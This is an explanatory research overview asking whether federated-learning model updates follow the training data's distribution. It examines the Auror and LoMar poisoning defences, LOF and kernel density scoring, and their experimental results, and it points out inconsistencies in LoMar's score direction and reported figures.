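# Do model updates in federated learning follow the distribution of the training data?

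## Federated learning, poisoned updates and detection by density

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stay on many separate devices, called clients, such as phones, hospital computers and sensors. Each client improves a copy of the model on its own data and sends only the resulting change to a central server, which merges the changes into the shared model. McMahan, Moore and colleagues proposed this method in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (2016) for tasks such as next-word prediction on phone keyboards, where the useful training data include passwords and private messages.

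Federated learning is vulnerable because a client can train on corrupted data or invent the update it sends, and the server has no dataset to inspect. Many defences examine the updates and discard the unusual ones. Some assume that updates follow the same distribution as the training data, so that odd data would produce an odd update. This assumption goes back to Auror, a defence from 2016, and Li, Qu and colleagues (2022) built a density-based detector on it in *LoMar*. How far the assumption holds and whether a detector needs it are open questions.

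### One round of training

Write $w$ for the model's parameters, the long list of numbers that training adjusts. Client $k$ holds $n_k$ examples, and $F_k(w)$ is the model's average loss (its average error) on them. Training proceeds in rounds. In round $t$:

1. The server picks a random fraction of the clients and sends them the current parameters $w_t$.
2. Each chosen client trains on its own examples and arrives at new parameters $w_{t+1}^k$.
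3. The client returns its update, $u_k = w_{t+1}^k - w_t$.
4. The server adds the weighted average of the updates to the shared model:

$$w_{t+1} = w_t + \sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}\, u_k$$

Here $n$ is the number of examples that the participating clients hold between them, so a client with more data has more weight.

Step 2 depends on the algorithm. In FedSGD each client takes a single gradient step on all its data, so $u_k = -\eta \nabla F_k(w_t)$. The gradient $\nabla F_k$ is the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and the learning rate $\eta$ sets the length of the step. In FedAvg the client takes many steps before sending its update. It splits its examples into batches of size $B$ and makes $E$ passes over them, for a total of $E n_k / B$ steps. With 600 examples, batches of 10 and five passes, the client takes 300 steps. FedSGD is the special case of FedAvg with one pass and the whole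 local dataset as one batch.

The extra local work reduces communication. McMahan and colleagues trained a convolutional network (a standard design for images) on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. FedSGD needed 626 rounds to reach 99% accuracy, and FedAvg with the settings above needed 20.

Updates are harder to interpret in FedAvg than in FedSGD. A FedSGD update is an average of one gradient per example, all taken at the same parameters. In FedAvg, each step starts from the parameters the previous step produced, so the update also depends on the order of the batches and the number of steps. A client with twice the data takes twice the steps, and its update may well be larger for that reason alone.

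### Honest differences and deliberate ones

Client data are IID (independent and identically distributed) when each client's examples amount to a random draw from one common pool. The expected local loss then equals the global loss, and honest clients differ only by chance. Otherwise the data are non-IID. To create a deliberately harsh non-IID case, McMahan and colleagues sorted the MNIST digits by label, cut them into 200 blocks of 300 and gave each of 100 clients two blocks, so that most clients held only two digits. With the same settings, FedAvg took 20 rounds on IID data and 229 on this split.

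That split is an example of label skew. *Federated Learning on Non-IID Data* (2021) defines label skew as a difference between clients in the label distribution $P_k(y)$, while $P(x|y)$, the distribution of inputs within a class, stays the same. One client may have mostly 7s and another mostly 2s, but a 7 looks much the same on both. *FL-CLEANER* (2025) adds feature skew (the same class looks different from client to client), quality skew and quantity skew. Feature and quality skew are hard to simulate unless a dataset comes with a natural partition, so most experiments use label and quantity skew. Published detection results therefore cover only part of the variety in real deployments.

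Most real federated systems probably have non-IID data. *Survey on Federated Learning Threats* (Rodríguez-Barroso, Jiménez López and colleagues, 2022) points out that most clients store only the data they generate themselves. It also notes that if the data were IID, nobody would know, because nobody can inspect it.

Poisoning adds deliberate differences. In label flipping, a client changes the labels of some examples but leaves the inputs and the training procedure unchanged. Tolpegin, Truex and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Data Poisoning Attacks Against Federated Learning Systems*, using 50 clients and CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. The malicious clients relabelled dogs as cats. When they made up 40% of the clients, the shared model recognised no dogs, but its overall accuracy fell only from 78.3% to 74.4%, so someone who watched overall accuracy could easily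 miss the attack. The attack also requires no skill and no knowledge of the model or of anyone else's data.

In model poisoning, an attacker alters the update directly rather than the training data. In one test, Li and colleagues had attackers compute a malicious update and multiply it by ten. Byzantine attacks are the extreme case, in which a client sends arbitrary numbers. Liang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey on Federated Learning Poisoning Attacks and Defenses*, observe that data poisoning also ends in changed parameters. This is one reason to regard model poisoning as the more serious threat, since a model poisoner can directly send any update that a poisoned dataset would produce. A model poisoner's update need not come from training on any data, so a theory of how updates relate to data does not cover it.

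The server has access to the model's architecture, the list of participating clients and what each of them sent, but it cannot open a client's dataset to check the labels. The updates are therefore its main evidence, and non-IID data make them ambiguous. *FL-CLEANER* explains that IID clients share similar statistical properties, so an attacker is easier to pick out, whereas under non-IID data an attacker can pass for a natural outlier.

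### Scoring an update by local density

A density-based defence treats each update as a point in space and distrusts points in sparse regions. It needs an estimate of how crowded a region is, and the kernel density estimate is a standard one. Chen (2017), in *A Tutorial on Kernel Density Estimation and Recent Advances*, gives it as

$$\hat p(x) = \frac{1}{n h^d} \sum_{i=1}^{n} K\!\left(\frac{x - X_i}{h}\right)$$

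where $X_1, \dots, X_n$ are now the observed points, $d$ is the number of dimensions and $K$ is a smooth bump, often the bell curve. The formula puts one bump on every observed point and adds them up. Where many points lie close together the bumps pile up and the estimate is high. The bandwidth $h$ sets the width of the bumps: too small, and the estimate is full of wiggles; too large, and real features blur away.

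Whether a low density is suspicious, however, depends on the density of the surrounding points. *LOF* (Breunig, Kriegel and colleagues, 2000) illustrates this with 502 points: 400 in a loose cluster, 100 in a tight one and two outliers. One outlier is closer to the tight cluster than the points of the loose cluster are to each other, so a rule with one fixed distance cannot flag it without also flagging members of the loose cluster. The paper's remedy, the local outlier factor (LOF), is the average density of a point's $k$ nearest neighbours divided by the point's own density. A value near 1 means that the point is about as crowded as its neighbours, and a higher value means that it is more isolated.

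LOF calculates a point's density as one divided by the average "reachability distance" from the point to its neighbours, rather than as a kernel estimate. The reachability distance from $p$ to a neighbour $o$ is either the ordinary distance between them or the distance from $o$ to its own $k$-th nearest neighbour, whichever is larger. This evens out random variation among points that are very close together.

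Suppose each update were a single number and five clients sent 0, 1, 2, 3 and 7. With $k = 2$, the nearest neighbours of 7 are 3 and 2, at distances of 4 and 5, so the average is 4.5 and the density is 1/4.5, or 0.22. The same calculation gives an average of 1.5 and a density of 0.67 for each of the other four points. The LOF of 7 is therefore 0.67/0.22 = 3, and every other point scores exactly 1.

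*Generalized Outlier Detection with Flexible Kernel Density Estimates* (Schubert, Zimek and Kriegel) splits methods of this family into two steps, estimating a point's density and then comparing it with its neighbours' density. A kernel estimate can therefore replace the reachability-based one in the first step. With a bell-curve kernel and $h = 1$, the results for the five updates are as follows.

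| Update | Kernel density | Neighbours' average density ÷ own | LOF |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.140 | 1.34 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.187 | 0.87 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.187 | 0.87 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.140 | 1.34 | 1 |
| 7 | 0.080 | 2.05 | 3 |

Both scores single out 7. The kernel version also makes 0 and 3 look slightly suspicious, but only because they are at the ends of the group. The size of a score means little by itself, because nearly all of the 0.080 at 7 comes from that point's own bump. Leaving each point's own bump out of the estimate gives a ratio of about 3,100 instead of 2.

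*Temporal Analysis of Adversarial Attacks in Federated Learning* (Mapakshi, Akther and Stamp, 2025) lists LOF among the common outlier detectors that a server can run when it aggregates updates. However, LOF can miss attackers who resemble each other. In a simple example, honest clients are at every whole number from 0 to 20 and four attackers are at 30, 31, 32 and 33. With $k = 2$, each attacker has only other attackers as neighbours and scores exactly 1, while the honest clients at 0, 1, 19 and 20 score 1.25 and so look more suspicious than the attackers. With $k = 4$, every attacker has an honest client among its neighbours, so the attackers score 1.71 and no honest client scores above 1.3. Choosing $k$ therefore means guessing how many attackers there are. Li and colleagues allow $k$ to go up to 40% of the number of clients for this reason.

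### Measuring a detector

The detection rate is the share of malicious clients that the detector flags, and the false positive rate is the share of honest clients that it flags. Precision is the share of flagged clients that are malicious, and it depends on how many attackers there are. The MNIST experiments of Li and colleagues have 1,000 honest clients and 100 attackers. With those numbers, a detector with a detection rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 10% would flag 90 attackers and 100 honest clients, a precision of 47%.

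Each detector also has a threshold, and moving it to catch more attackers also flags more honest clients. In the table above, flagging every client with a kernel ratio over 1.2 catches the outlier at 7 but also flags two of the four other clients. Flagging ratios over 1.5 catches only the outlier. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the detection rate against the false positive rate as the threshold moves. Random flagging gives the diagonal, with an area of 0.5 beneath it, and a perfect detector gives an area of 1. The area is also the chance that a randomly chosen attacker scores as more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest client, counting ties as half.

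Papers do not always use the same axes. Li and colleagues plot the share of clean updates that the server keeps against the share of malicious updates that it misses. The area under the curve is the same under either convention, but individual points must be read differently. For example, 0.1 on their horizontal axis means a detection rate of 90%.

### Three claims about updates

Arguments for these defences tend to mix three claims of different strength. The literal claim is that updates follow the same probability distribution as the training inputs, or a similar one. The informative claim is that updates depend on the local data enough to reveal some of its properties, such as which labels are common. McMahan and colleagues give an example in which the model takes in text as a list of which words occur. If the client sends the total gradient, the non-zero entries show exactly which words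 the user typed. The separability claim is that updates from poisoned clients lie apart from honest ones. Tolpegin and colleagues rely on this claim in their defence, which assumes that malicious updates have "unique characteristics" and which they tested on IID data.

It is tempting to read these as a chain, in which updates that mirror the data must reveal the data, and updates that reveal the data must expose bad data. Neither step is automatic:

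- Every training input is a fair coin toss, and each client sends the server a fresh toss of its own. Updates and inputs have the same distribution, and an update says nothing about the client's data.
- Each client sends the share of its examples that carry the label 7. The server learns something about every client's labels, but an attacker who holds 1s and 7s and has relabelled all the 1s sends 1.0, and so does an honest client who holds only 7s.

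The share of 7s is informative, but its distribution looks nothing like a distribution over images. An update can also stand well apart from the rest without carrying information about any data, as when a client sends random numbers multiplied by a large factor.

Evidence for one claim should therefore not be counted as evidence for another. An experiment that recovers a client's label mix from its update supports the informative claim but not the literal one. A high detection rate shows that updates were separable for that experiment's mix of clients and attack, possibly for reasons unrelated to the distribution of the inputs. A low rate is weaker evidence against separability than it looks, because the detector may have missed a real separation. For example, LOF with $k = 2$ accepts all four attackers at 30 to 33, even though they lie well apart from the other clients.

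## The view that updates follow the data distribution

*AUROR* (Shen, Tople and Saxena, 2016) bases a defence on the literal claim that updates follow the distribution of the training data. The defence was designed for a system similar to federated learning that Shokri and Shmatikov proposed in 2015. In that system, each client computes gradients on its own data, adds random noise to them for privacy and sends them to a server, which combines them into a shared model. Shen and colleagues call each noisy gradient value a "masked feature". Each model parameter has one, so a masked feature is a single entry of the update.

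The attackers in this setting can change only their own training data. They know the learning algorithm and may work together, but they make up fewer than half of the clients and cannot see anyone else's data. Because they send whatever gradients their poisoned data produce, every update comes from training on some dataset, so a link between updates and data should be at least as useful here as in any other setting.

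### Two observations about gradients

Auror rests on two observations. First, when every client is honest, the distribution δ′ of the masked features preserves the distribution δ of the training data, whatever δ is. Shen and colleagues write this as δ ∼ δ′. Second, poisoning changes the distribution of some masked features, which they call indicative features. On these features, malicious clients differ from honest clients, who still resemble each other.

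Shen and colleagues do not define the symbol ∼, and its usual meaning cannot be right here because an MNIST image consists of 784 numbers between 0 and 1, while a masked feature is a single number that can be positive or negative. In the examples they plot, the masked features are around 0.01 or smaller.

A more charitable reading is that the observation compares clients with each other. If every honest client draws its data from one distribution, starts from the same parameters and follows the same training procedure, the honest updates are also draws from one distribution. They differ only by chance, so a detector can look for clients whose updates differ by much more, which probably have different data. This is probably the best argument for Auror's premise, and it needs no theory of neural networks. However, it supports a weaker claim than the literal one, because the distribution of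 the updates need not resemble that of the images. It also fails once honest clients have non-IID data.

Shen and colleagues illustrate the second observation with malicious clients who label 7s as 8s. The researchers split the clients into two clusters and plotted each cluster's average gradient over ten iterations. The two averages were too similar to tell the clusters apart for one weight in the first hidden layer, but clearly different for one parameter in the final layer. Auror selected 64 indicative features in this experiment, all in the final layer. A single node in the first hidden layer has 784 weights, so these features are a very small part of the update.

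This result fits poorly with the literal claim, because the malicious clients had replaced their entire datasets and most entries of their updates still did not change enough to meet the cut-off. This may be partly because the cut-off is the same for every parameter, so a parameter whose gradients are always tiny can never meet it.

### How Auror picks out malicious clients

Auror runs before the server trains its final model:

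1. For each masked feature, the server divides the clients into two clusters, using the values they sent in the first ten epochs (passes over the data). It uses k-means, an algorithm that assigns each point to the nearer of two centres and moves the centres until they settle.
2. If the two centres are more than a distance α apart, the feature counts as indicative. Shen and colleagues set α to 0.02 for MNIST and 0.0045 for a dataset of traffic signs.
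3. For each indicative feature, a cluster with fewer than half of the clients is suspicious.
4. A client that lands in suspicious clusters for more than a share τ of the indicative features counts as malicious. They set τ to 50%.
5. The server discards the malicious clients' gradients and trains the model on the rest.

Suppose 21 of 30 clients send values near 0 for some feature and the other nine send values near 0.03. The centres are 0.03 apart, which exceeds the threshold of 0.02, so Auror treats the feature as indicative and the group of nine as suspicious. With 64 indicative features, Auror removes a client only if it is in the smaller group for at least 33 of them. This protects honest clients that send unusual values for a few features by chance.

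K-means always returns two clusters, even when every client is honest, so the threshold α is needed to distinguish real divisions from accidental ones. Shen and colleagues write that the right value of α depends on the original distribution of the training data. They give no procedure for finding that value, and the server has no access to the distribution. Li and colleagues object that Auror needs trusted training data to set the threshold, which they consider unrealistic in federated learning.

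### What Auror detected

Shen and colleagues tested Auror with 30 clients on two image datasets. For MNIST, each client had 2,000 images and the model was a multilayer perceptron with two hidden layers (a network in which every node connects to every node in the next layer). For the German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark (GTSRB), which has 43 kinds of sign, each client had 1,300 images and the model was a convolutional network.

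The attack was very effective without a defense. Averaged over all pairs of digits, the MNIST model classified 65% of the targeted images as the attackers' chosen digit when 10% of clients were malicious, and 96% when 30% were. On GTSRB, 30% malicious clients made the model classify 79% of bicycle-crossing signs as wild-animal crossings and 61% of 20 km/h limits as 80 km/h.

Auror found every malicious client on both datasets when they made up 10%, 20% or 30% of the total. After the server removed them, the attacks succeeded less than 5% of the time, and the models lost at most three percentage points of accuracy compared with training on clean data. Shen and colleagues do not tabulate false positives, but they give examples of how close honest clients came to being flagged. In the experiment with 7s and 8s, two honest clients each landed in suspicious clusters for three of the 64 indicative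 features. In a traffic-sign experiment, two honest clients each landed in them for two of nine features, which is also well short of half.

These results are strong evidence that the updates were separable in this setting, but weaker evidence about why. A malicious client kept only its images of one class, copied them until its dataset was full again, and gave them all the same wrong label. This changed the inputs drastically as well as the labels, whereas ordinary label flipping changes only the labels. The experiments do not appear to have included an honest client that happened to hold only 5s, which would probably also send an unusual update. Rodríguez-Barroso and colleagues regard this as the main problem with Auror, because k-means could fail to find the right clusters when client data are non-IID.

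Shen and colleagues also considered whether an attacker could avoid detection by using fewer malicious clients. On MNIST, Auror caught even a single malicious client among the 30. On GTSRB, with one malicious client, its detection rate was 60%, but the attack succeeded only 3% of the time.

The other way is to poison only part of each malicious client's data. The table gives the average results for labeling 5s as 3s on MNIST. The success rates seem to be for the model before Auror removes any clients, since they stay high even where Auror caught every attacker.

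| Malicious clients | Share of their data poisoned | Detection rate | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 14% | 33% | 21% |
| 10% | 18% | 100% | 20% |
| 10% | 20% | 100% | 21% |
| 20% | 14% | 0% | 34% |
| 20% | 18% | 100% | 38% |
| 20% | 20% | 100% | 45% |
| 30% | 14% | 74% | 54% |
| 30% | 18% | 100% | 69% |
| 30% | 20% | 100% | 68% |

The rows at 18% and 20% are impressive because the malicious clients presumably kept most of their ordinary images, so Auror was detecting a few hundred wrong labels rather than a dataset with nine digits missing. But with 20% of the clients malicious, detection falls from 100% to 0% as the poisoned share drops from 18% (360 images per client) to 14% (280 images).

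Shen and colleagues reply that an attacker who dilutes the poisoned data enough to escape detection also weakens the attack. With 20% malicious clients, full poisoning succeeded 91% of the time on average over the digit pairs, while the attack that fully escaped detection succeeded 34% of the time and lowered the model's overall accuracy by three points. They conclude that such an attacker cannot achieve the goal.

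The reply is only partly convincing. Auror does force the attacker to accept a much lower success rate than full poisoning would give. Near the point where detection fails, though, going from certain detection to none reduced the success rate by only four points, from 38% to 34%. An attacker might well be satisfied with a model that reads a third of all 5s as 3s.

The traffic-sign results support the reply even less. With 20% malicious clients, the attack succeeded an average of 22% of the time at 90% poisoned data, where Auror caught every malicious client, and 31% of the time at 50% poisoned data, where it caught a third of them. These averages are noisy, with individual success rates at 90% poisoned data ranging from 1.6% to 57.8%, but they do not show the attack weakening steadily as it becomes harder to detect.

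The collapse also shows a limit to Auror's premise. A client with 14% poisoned data has a different data distribution from an honest client, but its update may not differ enough for Auror to detect it.

### LoMar's score, step by step

Auror looks for one division that splits all the clients into two groups. Li and colleagues consider this the wrong approach, because a malicious update can stay close to honest ones by changing only a few parameters. LoMar instead compares each update with its nearest neighbours, in the manner of the local outlier factor. Its first phase computes a score:

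1. For update $u_i$, find the $k$ nearest other updates by squared Euclidean distance.
2. Split every update by output label, so that $u_i^r$ holds the parameters that belong to label $r$.
3. For each label, compute a kernel density estimate at $u_i^r$ from the neighbours alone:

$$\tilde q(u_i^r) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} K\!\left(\frac{u_i^r-u_{i,j}^r}{h}\right)$$

4. Divide the average density of the neighbours by the update's own density:

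$$F(i)^r = \frac{\sum_{j=1}^{k}\tilde q(u_j^r)}{k\,\tilde q(u_i^r)}$$

5. Multiply the results for all $R$ labels to get the "malicious factor", $F(i) = \prod_{r=1}^{R} F(i)^r$.

In the second phase, the server compares $F(i)$ with a threshold $\epsilon$ and discards the updates on the wrong side of it.

The split by label is natural for the logistic regression model that Li and colleagues use on MNIST, because its single layer has a separate set of 784 weights and one bias for each digit. In a deep network, most parameters affect the outputs for every label, and Li and colleagues give no rule for dividing them.

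The product in the last step treats the labels as independent. Li and colleagues also equate it with a single ratio of joint densities, but the two generally differ. For example, if one neighbour has densities of 1 and 3 on two labels and another has 3 and 1, the average of their joint densities is 3, but the product of their average densities is 4. The algorithm as printed uses the product of the separate factors.

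Multiplying also compounds small deviations. The table shows this by applying LoMar's formulas, with $k = 2$ and $h = 1$, to the five one-number updates from the earlier example (0, 1, 2, 3 and 7). It uses the kernel as printed, which has the plain distance in the exponent instead of the squared distance used in a bell curve. The last two columns apply a threshold of 1 in each direction.

| Update | Density | $F$ | Keep if $F \ge 1$ | Keep if $F \le 1$ |
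|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.194 | 1.24 | keep | discard |
| 1 | 0.242 | 0.90 | discard | keep |
| 2 | 0.242 | 0.90 | discard | keep |
| 3 | 0.194 | 1.24 | keep | discard |
| 7 | 0.043 | 5.03 | keep | discard |

Suppose there are ten labels. An honest client at the edge of the group on every label, with a factor of 1.24 for each, gets a total score of about 9. An attacker who is as isolated as the 7 on two labels and central on the other eight gets about 11. The two are hard to tell apart by score, even though only the attacker is far from everyone else on any label.

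### Where LoMar assumes that updates resemble inputs

The main text of LoMar makes a fairly mild version of the claim. Li and colleagues agree with Auror that a server without access to the training data can approximate the data's distribution by studying the parameters of the updates. The literal claim that updates follow the data distribution is in Appendix B, which justifies the definition of $F(i)$.

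In the appendix, Li and colleagues start from a client's data, with inputs $x$ and labels $y$, and write the classifier's prediction as $\mathrm{softmax}(u_i^T x + b)$, where softmax turns scores into probabilities. Citing Auror, they state that the update is highly correlated with the distribution of the training data, and they therefore assume that $u_i$ "follows a similar distribution with" $x$. They then treat the parameters for different labels as independent and arrive at the product over labels.

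The claim that updates follow the data distribution is much stronger than the claim that they carry information about the data. Almost nobody would dispute some version of the weaker claim, but correlation does not imply the stronger one. A person's height correlates with their shoe size, for example, but the two have different distributions. The appendix contains no measurement or derivation to support the stronger claim, and whether it could be derived from the algebra of gradients is a separate question.

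LoMar does not need to assume that updates follow the data distribution. The server computes every density from distances between updates and never uses an input $x$. The appendix also multiplies the numerator and denominator of the ratio by the label probability $\mathbb{P}(y)$, which cancels. $F(i)$ is therefore the same whether or not updates resemble inputs. The assumption matters only for interpreting $F(i)$, because it offers a reason to think that an isolated update comes from unusual data.

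### Which way the score points

As defined, $F(i)$ is high for outliers, just as LOF is. In the table above, the update at 7 scores 5.03 and the most central updates score 0.90. But the printed decision rule labels a client clean if $F(i) \ge \epsilon$ and malicious if $F(i) < \epsilon$. With a threshold of 1, this rule keeps the outlier and discards the two most central clients.

The mismatch in the draft remains in the accepted journal manuscript by Li and colleagues, which has the same definition of $F(i)$ and the same rule in both the text and the algorithm.

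The rest of the paper is inconsistent about whether a high $F(i)$ marks an update as suspicious. The name "malicious factor" suggests that it does, and the theorem on false alarms counts a clean update with $F(i)$ above the threshold as wrongly flagged by the defence. Yet Li and colleagues also write that a higher $F(i)$ means an update is closer to the centre of its neighbourhood, which is the reverse of what the formula gives.

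The origin of the score shows which direction makes sense. *A Local Density-Based Approach for Local Outlier Detection* (Tang and He, 2016) defines the same ratio of average neighbouring density to own density, but uses a wider set of neighbours. It flags an object when the ratio is above a threshold, and a value much larger than 1 indicates an outlier. LoMar cites this paper, its false-alarm theorem closely follows the one there, and Bo Tang co-wrote both papers.

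Li and colleagues probably ran their experiments with a score that ranked honest clients above attackers. The rule as printed would tend to keep isolated attackers and discard honest clients, so it could hardly produce the good results they report. In Appendix D, raising $\epsilon$ above 1 also lowered overall accuracy, and they suggest that the defence was then removing clean updates. This fits a program that computed the inverse of the printed ratio, own density over neighbours' density, and kept the clients with high values. If they had used $F(i)$ as printed and only reversed the inequality, raising the threshold would have removed fewer clients. This is an inference from the text, and anyone reimplementing LoMar should check the direction of the score first.

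Even with the direction corrected, the threshold is a problem. Li and colleagues set $\epsilon = \min\{1, \epsilon_m\}$, where $\epsilon_m$ comes from the theorem on false alarms. That theorem bounds the probability of flagging a clean update by $e^{-C(\epsilon_m-1)^2}$, where $C$ is a positive quantity that depends on the number of neighbours, the bandwidth, the volume of the neighbourhood and $\epsilon_m$. The proof concerns values of $\epsilon_m$ above 1, so the minimum is always 1. But at $\epsilon_m = 1$ the exponent is zero and the bound is 1, so the theorem allows a false alarm on every clean client.

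Their other theorem is that the score of a clean update tends to 1 as the number of clients grows. With finitely many clients, the scores of clean updates will fall on both sides of 1, so a threshold of exactly 1 could remove a large share of them. In the small example, the corrected rule discards 0 and 3 along with 7. When the data are IID, this might do little harm to the model, because the remaining clean updates are much like the discarded ones. Good model accuracy therefore does not prove that a detector has few false positives.

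### What LoMar achieved

Li and colleagues tested LoMar against label flipping on MNIST, KDDCup99 (network traffic records in 23 classes) and a set of Amazon reviews with 50 classes. They used logistic regression for all three. In the main comparison, every client held a random sample of the whole dataset, so the honest clients' data was IID. The KDDCup99 experiment included three attackers and 23 honest clients, and the Amazon experiment included five attackers and 50 honest clients.

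Li and colleagues compared LoMar with established defences. Krum discards updates that are far from the others in Euclidean distance. FoolsGold compares the angles of updates and reduces the influence of suspicious ones. Median takes the middle value of each parameter across clients. Li and colleagues ran FoolsGold without its memory of earlier rounds, which they regard as a breach of privacy, so the comparison does not measure how well the full version performs.

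Each cell below gives test accuracy first on all labels and then on the label under attack.

| Defence | MNIST | KDDCup99 | Amazon |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 93.1%, 98.2% | 98.0%, 99.6% | 99.0%, 99.4% |
| Attack, no defence | 88.4%, 7.8% | 80.0%, 1.5% | 90.0%, 1.5% |
| LoMar | 91.2%, 97.7% | 97.1%, 99.1% | 97.0%, 98.8% |
| FoolsGold + Krum | 81.2%, 99.6% | 95.7%, 98.5% | 90.1%, 96.0% |
| FoolsGold | 78.3%, 91.1% | 90.1%, 98.9% | 92.2%, 97.1% |
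| Krum | 88.3%, 5.1% | 69.2%, 2.2% | 82.3%, 8.4% |
| Median | 65.5%, 92.5% | 55.5%, 97.1% | 57.2%, 95.9% |

LoMar has the best overall accuracy of any defence on all three datasets and comes within two percentage points of the unattacked model. It also recovers almost all of the accuracy on the attacked label, although FoolsGold with Krum does slightly better there on MNIST. LoMar's main advantage seems to be that it protects the attacked label without damaging the others.

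However, some of the MNIST figures for the alternatives must be wrong. Li and colleagues report that the undefended model was 92.5% accurate on the labels that the attack did not involve. If eight digits average 92.5% and the attacked digit has 7.8%, even a perfect score on the remaining digit gives an overall accuracy of about 85%, not the reported 88.4%. The same calculation gives at most 76% for Krum, against a reported 88.3%, and at most 60% for FoolsGold, against 78.3%. LoMar's own figures pass this check. The error may be in the overall accuracies or in those for the other labels, so the exact margins on MNIST are somewhat uncertain.

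The strength of the poison is also unclear. The results are reported for τ = 0.1, where τ has a different meaning from Auror's τ. Li and colleagues define it as the share of an attacker's examples with flipped labels but later discuss it as the share of clients that are malicious. On the first reading, 100 attackers among 1,100 clients would have flipped less than 1% of all the training data, and a drop in accuracy on a digit from 98.2% to 7.8% would be surprising. The second reading is more plausible, and if it is correct, the experiments do not test the diluted poison that defeated Auror.

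A harder MNIST test had four groups of attackers, and each group flipped a different pair of digits. LoMar reached 88.5% overall, compared with 80.2% for FoolsGold and 70.5% with no defence. This is a good result for a local method, since the attackers did not form a single cluster. FoolsGold still did better than LoMar on some of the attacked digits, such as the 8s (93.8% compared with 83.6%).

Most of the evidence for LoMar comes from single-layer models. The only deep network in the experiments was SqueezeNet, a compact convolutional network, which Li and colleagues trained on faces from VGGFace2 with 200 honest clients and 20 attackers. Test accuracy on the attacked labels was 78.9% with no defence, 83.1% with FoolsGold with Krum, and 83.9% with LoMar. Overall accuracy was 87.2%, 88.4% and 89.7% respectively. LoMar again had the highest accuracy, but its lead on the attacked labels was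 less than a point, and the attack did far less damage than in the other experiments.

ROC curves measure detection more directly than model accuracy does. LoMar had the best curve on MNIST and VGGFace2 and the second best on the other two datasets, behind FoolsGold combined with Krum on KDDCup99 and behind FoolsGold alone on Amazon. Krum performed close to random flagging on MNIST. Li and colleagues plot the curves but do not report the areas under them, so the size of the differences is hard to judge. In their tests on clients with unequal data, every defence lost accuracy, but LoMar lost the least.

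In the model-poisoning test in Appendix A, where updates were multiplied by ten, LoMar did better than the alternatives but was far from secure. At a malicious ratio of 40% on MNIST, LoMar's accuracy was 77.2% overall and 63.3% on the attacked label. As the ratio rose from 10% to 40%, FoolsGold with Krum fell from 83.5% to 21.4% accuracy on the attacked label.

The literal claim does not cover updates like these, so LoMar's partial success here is evidence only for separability.

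### Whether later defences repeat the premise

LoMar seems to be the only later defence that explicitly adopts the literal claim. Li, Cheng and colleagues (2019), a different team from LoMar's, rejected it in an early successor to Auror, *Abnormal Client Behavior Detection in Federated Learning*. They describe Auror as assuming that the masked features preserve the distribution of the training data, and call this "not applicable to federated learning". They do not explain why, but they reject Krum because federated data are not IID, and they may have had the same objection in mind. Their own detector learns to compress and reconstruct earlier updates, and treats any new update that it reconstructs badly as suspect. This requires new honest updates to resemble earlier ones, but does not require either to reflect the inputs.

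Other papers assume directly that poisoned updates can be separated from honest ones. *Precision Guided Approach to Mitigate Data Poisoning Attacks in Federated Learning* (Kumar, Mohan and Machiry, 2024) bases its defence on a "deviating update hypothesis": the updates of a client with poisoned data will differ from those of honest clients, and including them will reduce the model's accuracy. Like Shen and colleagues, Kumar, Mohan and Machiry consider only attackers who can change nothing but their data. The literal claim that updates follow the data distribution would be most natural in this setting, but their defence does not rely on it.

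Density-based methods have also moved to narrower assumptions. *Runtime Backdoor Detection for Federated Learning via Representational Dissimilarity Analysis* (2025) applies the local outlier factor (LOF) to clients. It assumes that every malicious model has at least one honest model among its $k$ nearest neighbours, for a suitable $k$ of at most half the number of clients, and derives from its assumptions that malicious clients have a lower density than their honest neighbours. The neighbour assumption rules out the case where attackers have only each other as neighbours, in which LOF is weak, and it concerns the geometry of the models rather than the data. *KeTS* (2025) also uses kernel density estimation, but applies it to trust scores that it assigns to clients rather than to the updates themselves.

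*GShield* (2025) departs furthest from Auror's premise. It claims to work without assumptions about how client data are distributed. It fits a Gaussian distribution to the behaviour of honest clients, using updates collected in an opening phase that it assumes is free of attackers.

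## The view that updates only carry information about the data

A detector may be able to rely on the informative claim, which is much weaker than Auror's premise, if the server can infer some property of the client's data from an update. *Unveiling Client Privacy Leakage from Public Dataset Usage in Federated Distillation* (2025) defines this task for labels as finding a function that estimates the share of each label from what the server can observe of a client's model.

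Most of the evidence comes from research on topics other than poisoning. Some researchers group clients with similar data so that each group can have its own model, and others study how much private data a server could extract.

### Shared data and the direction of updates

In *Clustered Federated Learning*, Sattler, Müller and Samek (2019) prove a result about the cosine similarity of two updates, which is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions.

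Suppose each client draws its data from one of two distributions and has so many examples that its loss equals the expected loss for its group, $R_1$ or $R_2$. Joint training minimises $a_1R_1 + a_2R_2$, where $a_1$ and $a_2$ are the two groups' shares of the data. At a stationary point, where the joint objective has no slope left, the gradients cancel:

$$a_1 \nabla R_1 + a_2 \nabla R_2 = 0$$

The two groups' gradients are either both zero, so that one model suits both groups, or exactly opposite. If they are opposite, the gradients of two clients have a cosine similarity of 1 when the clients share a distribution and −1 when they do not. The server can therefore sort the clients perfectly without seeing any of their data.

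Real clients have limited data, so their gradients are noisy. Let $\gamma$ be the size of a client's error relative to its group's true gradient. If there are two distributions and every client has the same $\gamma$, the theorem guarantees a similarity of at least $1-2\gamma^2$ between clients in the same group and at most $-(1-2\gamma^2)$ between clients in different groups. When the error is half as large as the gradient, these bounds are 0.5 and −0.5, which is still a wide gap.

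The guarantee weakens as the number of distributions grows. With eleven distributions and no noise, clients on opposite sides of the best split can still have a similarity of up to 0.95. This is a worst case. In simulations with random gradients, Sattler and colleagues could almost always find a correct split when there were more than ten distributions.

The theorem requires that training has reached a stationary point, that every client has enough data, and that the server compares full gradients. Sattler and colleagues tested how much each condition matters. They split 20 clients into four groups and swapped a different pair of labels, such as 1s and 7s, in each group's data. After 50 rounds, about 20 images per client were enough to separate the groups on MNIST, and about 500 on CIFAR-10. With 100 images per client on MNIST and 1,500 on CIFAR-10, about ten rounds were enough. Updates from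 three passes over the local data separated the groups better than full gradients did, so the full-gradient condition seems to matter least.

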